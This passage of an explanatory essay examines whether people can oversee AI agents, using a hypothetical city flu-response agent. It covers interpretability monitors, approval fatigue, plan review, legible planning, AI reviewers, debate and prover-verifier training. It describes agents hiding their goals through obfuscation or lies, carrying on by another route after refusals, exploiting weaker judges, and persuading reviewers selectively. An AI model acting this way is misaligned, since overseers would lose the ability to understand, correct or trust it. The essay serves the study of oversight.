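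Nanda's other worry, that understanding each neuron doesn't guarantee understanding what they do together, matters more for disclosure. If 3 per cent of neurons are unexplained and a decision depends on 20 neurons, the chance that all 20 are understood is about 54 per cent, and the flu agent's choice between notices and closures surely involves far more than 20. Cammarata proposes mapping everything, because each neuron that researchers understand limits the possible explanations of its neighbours. He expects deception to consist of many smaller parts that nobody will recognise without such a map.

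Anthropic's interpretability team has, for now, moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms, towards work likely to help with safety at once or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). It did so because models increasingly reason without writing it down, and people need to know why systems misbehave while those systems are still in use. Anthropic's monitors for its deployed systems now rely on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

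### Reading the December form

The health officer could not do any of this alone. A city that rents a model over the internet receives its text but not its activations, so the developer would have to run the check, and would want it to find nothing wrong. If the model's weights were public, the city could hire an independent examiner. Anthropic has released its code, along with trained describers for several open models.

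A probe needs far less computation than a describer, so it can cover the whole winter. A describer writes about 500 words or pieces of words for every point it examines, which makes it impractical beyond roughly 10,000 points, even for a single transcript. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 statements, 10 of them false in a way that matters, and the probe catches 9 of those but also flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. The officer gets about 109 alarms, about 100 of them false. The describer could then examine those 109.

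If the tool's passage at the point where the form credits residents' choices mentions the officer's dislike of closures, the city can test that lead by running copies of the agent with and without the information about her. The sentence about lasting harm is harder to test, but if the passage there mentions tumours, the officer would know to ask a cancer specialist what a month's delay does to 1,500 patients. If the passage mentions nothing of the kind, that should reassure her very little, because an auditor using the same tool to look for the hidden motive missed it more than eight times in ten.

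## Whether people can judge what they are shown

Even if every line on the December form is true and nothing important is missing, the health officer still has to find the line that matters, work out what it implies and decide whether to accept it. She may receive more requests than she can read. A plan may be too complicated to follow in the time she has. It may also rest on concepts that she, and perhaps everyone else, lacks.

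### Too many requests

If a city has 40 AI agents that each ask for approval ten times a day, the officer who reviews their requests gets 400 a day. At 30 seconds each, they would take her three hours and 20 minutes. Thirty seconds is long enough to approve a notice about clinic hours, but not to check whether the council could cancel a contract.

Programmers already have to judge what AI systems show them, because coding agents often ask permission before running a command. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the resulting *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people approve them unread.

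Anthropic also commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request was swapped for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing human approval with its own automated check.

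Smaller studies suggest the same. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users read permission requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that human approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For the health officer, the equivalent would be a request to "sign contract 14" with no explanation of what the contract would do.

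People also can't always tell whether an agent is respecting their refusals. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had turned down several requests, after which the agent carried on by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still keeping to the limit that the refusals were meant to set.

One remedy is to ask less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting Claude Code act freely inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of the computer, cut the number of requests by 84 per cent. The same cut would reduce the officer's 400 requests to 64, or about half an hour's reading. However, a sandbox protects people only if somebody has set it up correctly, and the flu agent's notices are useful only if they leave the sandbox.

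Another option is to choose which requests she reads. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that passing too many actions to a person can make a system less safe. If 10 of the 400 requests are harmful and the officer catches them at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, she stops one or two. Suppose instead that software picks out the 40 requests it rates riskiest, including 8 of the harmful ones, and she spends five minutes on each. Even if she catches only half of those 8, she stops four in the same three hours and 20 minutes. The two harmful requests that the software missed go through unreviewed.

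### Reviewing the plan instead

The officer could also approve one plan instead of hundreds of actions. People seem to take plans more seriously, since Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four ways. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies that involved a plan, but these strategies gave people much less of an advantage in stopping a problematic action once it had appeared on the screen.

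*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what happens when people can change an AI agent's plan. Its 248 participants used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both and the rest could do neither.

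On a five-point scale, plans that people could edit averaged 3.6 or 3.7, compared with 3.8 for plans they couldn't edit. On average, editing made all three of the initially perfect plans worse and improved only one of the three flawed plans. It also didn't help people judge which plans deserved their trust. On the flawed plans, participants' trust matched the plan's quality at most 27 per cent of the time in any group, largely because they trusted plans that looked plausible. Participants also found the work more mentally demanding when they could edit.

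Correcting the agent while it worked sometimes helped more. In a travel task, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary when carrying it out, a mistake that reviewing the plan could not have caught. Letting people step in raised the success rate from about 5 to about 22 per cent. The participants were online workers offered a small bonus, and the agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. A health officer knows more about her city than these workers knew about the tasks, but a newer agent's mistakes are probably harder to spot.

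Asking reviewers questions might make them think harder. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group first answered a question about the plan's hidden assumptions, another answered a "what if" question about changing a step, a third answered both, and a fourth answered neither. The assumptions group accepted faulty work least often and the "what if" group most often, and only the difference between these two groups was statistically reliable. Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" question was more helpful. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the group asked nothing, so the evidence that either question helps is weak.

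#### Confident and wrong

The officer probably can't tell from her own confidence whether she has reviewed a plan well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers supervised a coding agent. Some of its programs contained an error that the automatic checks didn't catch, and the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such errors. In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

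An obvious failure made them more careful, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that occasionally sending the officer a plan with a known fault would make her read the next plan more carefully, though perhaps not the one after that.

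A better layout doesn't necessarily solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, much as the December form does. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with an editable diagram of a finished task, which helped 20 users find errors. The users succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. For the officer, that would mean phoning a care home as well as reading the form.

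Approving an AI agent's plans does not give people the same practice as making plans themselves. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, and also cite developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that, besides planning jointly with the agent, they oversaw it by setting limits beforehand, watching it work and reviewing the result.

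### Explanations that fit the reader

A forty-page plan might become manageable if the agent explained only what its reader needs. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, treat explanation as *model reconciliation*. A plan surprises somebody when her picture of the situation, or of what the system is trying to do, differs from the system's own. The system therefore identifies the differences and tells her about those that matter, much as a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague.

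Suppose the officer would have sent the 5,000 doses to schools because she believes they prevent one death per 1,000 doses there and one per 2,000 in care homes. The agent estimates one per 500 for care homes. Once it tells her this, she can see that its plan prevents 10 deaths and hers prevents 5. But she also doesn't know that the care-home visits would take nurses from routine clinics, whereas the schools have their own nurses. The shortest explanation that makes the plan look right leaves this out, although it might change her mind back. A good explanation has to include any difference between what she and the agent believe that could reverse her decision, even if she already agrees with the plan.

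Every simplified account leaves something out, and the agent usually chooses what. A summary can also hide mistakes in how the agent carried out its plan. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tests, an agent ordering a pizza reported that it had added three items to the basket. The participant believed it, but the basket contained two. A list of every click would have let the participant find the mistake, but hardly anyone would read it.

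#### Actions that show their purpose

An agent can also make its goal easier to recognise by choosing different actions. This is *legible planning*. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, imagine an observer who expects the agent to be efficient. For each goal the agent might have, the observer calculates

R = cost of the cheapest plan for that goal / cost of the cheapest plan for that goal that includes the actions seen so far

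and then gives each goal a probability proportional to e^(R/τ), assuming that all the goals seemed equally likely at first. A smaller τ makes the observer draw firmer conclusions.

Suppose the officer thinks the agent is preparing either care-home visits or a mass clinic in the stadium, and each would cost £10,000. Ordering vaccine fits both plans equally well, so R is 1 for both and each plan keeps a probability of 50 per cent. Hiring minibuses adds nothing to the cost of the care-home plan but would double the cost of the stadium plan, so R is 1 for the care homes and 0.5 for the stadium. With τ at 0.25, the probability of the care-home plan rises to 88 per cent. A legible agent would therefore hire the minibuses early, even if waiting would save money. Persiani and Hellström found that legible behaviour is generally somewhat less efficient.

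The method works only for goals that the observer has thought of. If the officer never considers that the agent might be protecting its own budget, none of its actions will lead her to that conclusion. An agent can also use the same calculations to hide its goal, by choosing actions that fit several goals equally well. Sreedharan and colleagues devote a chapter to such obfuscation and to lies.

### Yampolskiy's argument

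In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes two claims about advanced AI. The first, *unexplainability*, is that no explanation of certain decisions can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second, *incomprehensibility*, is that no human can completely understand any completely accurate explanation of certain decisions.

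Yampolskiy illustrates the first claim with a system that uses a hundred facts about a person to decide on a mortgage. The applicant would learn very little from a list of all hundred facts and their weights, and an explanation naming only the top two would be inaccurate. If the top two are worth 30 points each, the other 98 are worth half a point each and approval takes 100 points, the applicant passes with 109, but the two facts in the explanation add up to only 60, too few for approval.

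The general argument comes from data compression. A useful explanation must be shorter than the full calculation but keep everything relevant, and no method can shorten every input without losing information. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so the eight can't all have different shorter codes. For the second claim, Yampolskiy points to the gap in intelligence. He gives the example of adults telling small children that a stork brings babies, and expects the gap between people and a superintelligent system to be wider.

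The compression argument shows that some decisions have no shorter exact description, but not that the decisions a council cares about are among them. The officer also needs to know only what will happen to the patients, and a summary can be accurate about that while leaving out much of the calculation. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. In Yampolskiy's own example, a chess program explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. A much weaker program can check that without information about how the stronger one found it.

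Few plans for a city have a result as easy to recognise as checkmate, and some may depend on concepts that nobody has. The flu agent's forecast might rest on a pattern in bus journeys, pharmacy sales and school absences that no word describes. If it calls the pattern "social mixing", the officer will think she understands it, and she'll be wrong on days when the pattern differs from social mixing. Sreedharan and colleagues describe methods that train a system to translate its internal representations into a vocabulary it shares with people. People can also learn new concepts, as many did with the reproduction number during the Covid pandemic, but the week before a cold snap is too little time.

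Yampolskiy considers a system that makes only decisions it can explain, but rejects the idea because the system's decisions would no longer be the best available. Many councils would accept worse decisions for the sake of understanding them. Suppose the best plan that anyone can understand prevents 20 deaths, and the agent offers one that nobody can understand and says it prevents 22. If the agent is right, choosing the plan people understand means two more deaths, and that number will rise if the gap between the plans grows. But the council has no evidence for the figure of 22 except the agent's claim.

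### AI reviewers

The officer could ask a second AI system to read the plan for her. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and it did equally well early and late in a session. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that it had allowed. Those commands were clearly dangerous, whereas moving 1,500 check-ups to January is a matter of judgment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

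Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had eight AI models look for mistakes in 237 worked solutions to difficult physics questions. The models averaged 0.64 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. When they were given the correct final answer, they averaged 0.80. The answer helped mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and didn't measurably help with the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

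The researchers then told seven of the reviewers that a solution's wrong answer was known to be correct. The share of faulty solutions these reviewers flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. A reviewer that accepts a conclusion may therefore stop finding fault with the argument for it. If the flu plan described its forecast as coming from the city's approved simulator, an AI reviewer might accept the forecast and overlook faults in the reasoning behind it.

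The officer may also have little say over how such a reviewer works. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often let users choose only between answering permission requests themselves and handing them to an AI reviewer they can barely control.

### Debate before a human judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 having two equally capable AI systems argue opposite sides of a question while a person, or a weaker AI system, decides which is right. Each side has a reason to point out what the other leaves out. If one argues for sending nurses to care homes, the other can bring up the postponed check-ups, so the officer doesn't need to have thought of them herself.

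Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people, such as supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which might be the false one.

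Judges who read debates were right 57.6 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. The five human experiments had 507 participants, or roughly 100 each, and a group that size could quite easily score 57.6 per cent by guessing. The judges' improvement on their own starting point is better evidence. But that improvement came on topics with a settled answer, whereas two sides could argue about theatre closures without either being wrong.

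AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0. That drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't assume debate will work in a fully automated system. Earlier experiments also had mixed results. Debate helped judges when the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see, but without that advantage it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Developers can also use debate to train models, and Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues as the first evidence that this reduces reward hacking.

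### Training answers to be checkable

A developer can also train a system to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. In a *prover-verifier game*, a strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell correct ones from incorrect ones. The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it plays a "helpful" role and with incorrect ones when it plays a "sneaky" role. The verifier learns from the sneaky solutions, and the helpful prover has to write more clearly to distinguish its solutions from them.

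Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 on school mathematics problems. As training went on, people with little time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to check, but that model also solved more problems than the one trained to be checkable. The gain in clarity therefore came with some loss of ability, much as it does in legible planning.

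The game requires someone who knows which solutions are correct. School mathematics has an answer key, but the city won't know until February how many deaths the December plan prevented, and it may never learn what effect postponing the check-ups had. Solutions with correct answers can also contain mistakes along the way, as 24 of 154 did on Yeadon and colleagues' physics questions.

### Persuading the reviewer

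AI reviewers, debates and prover-verifier games all end with a reader's verdict, and rewarding a system for favourable verdicts can teach it to persuade instead of inform. Carro and colleagues cite a study in which debaters trained with a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. In Kirchner's game, people became worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions as the prover was trained further. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop outside the laboratory, because developers commonly train models on human feedback. Training an agent on approvals that people clicked without reading would reinforce whatever people approve without reading.

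Yampolskiy expects advanced systems to tailor convincing lies to a particular person's limitations, and is surprised that anyone would propose making people the targets of competing explanations. There is little evidence on how persuasive current systems are in a formal debate. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes an AI system that won 17 of 20 simulated rounds against cases written by people, but another AI system picked the winners.

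An AI system can persuade people without saying anything false. The flu agent can truthfully describe the same plan as "10 fewer deaths" or as "1,500 patients wait another month", and it could learn from the officer's past decisions which description she tends to approve. Debate has an advantage here because the other side can supply the description that the first side leaves out.

Using several judges also makes it harder to win by appealing to one person's habits. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, human judges' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when they cast weighted votes, the best result for people in the study. Discussion can undo some of this gain. On panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one, but the reverse was true on mixed panels. The city might therefore do better to show the plan to councillors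 who already disagree about theatre closures than to one health officer.
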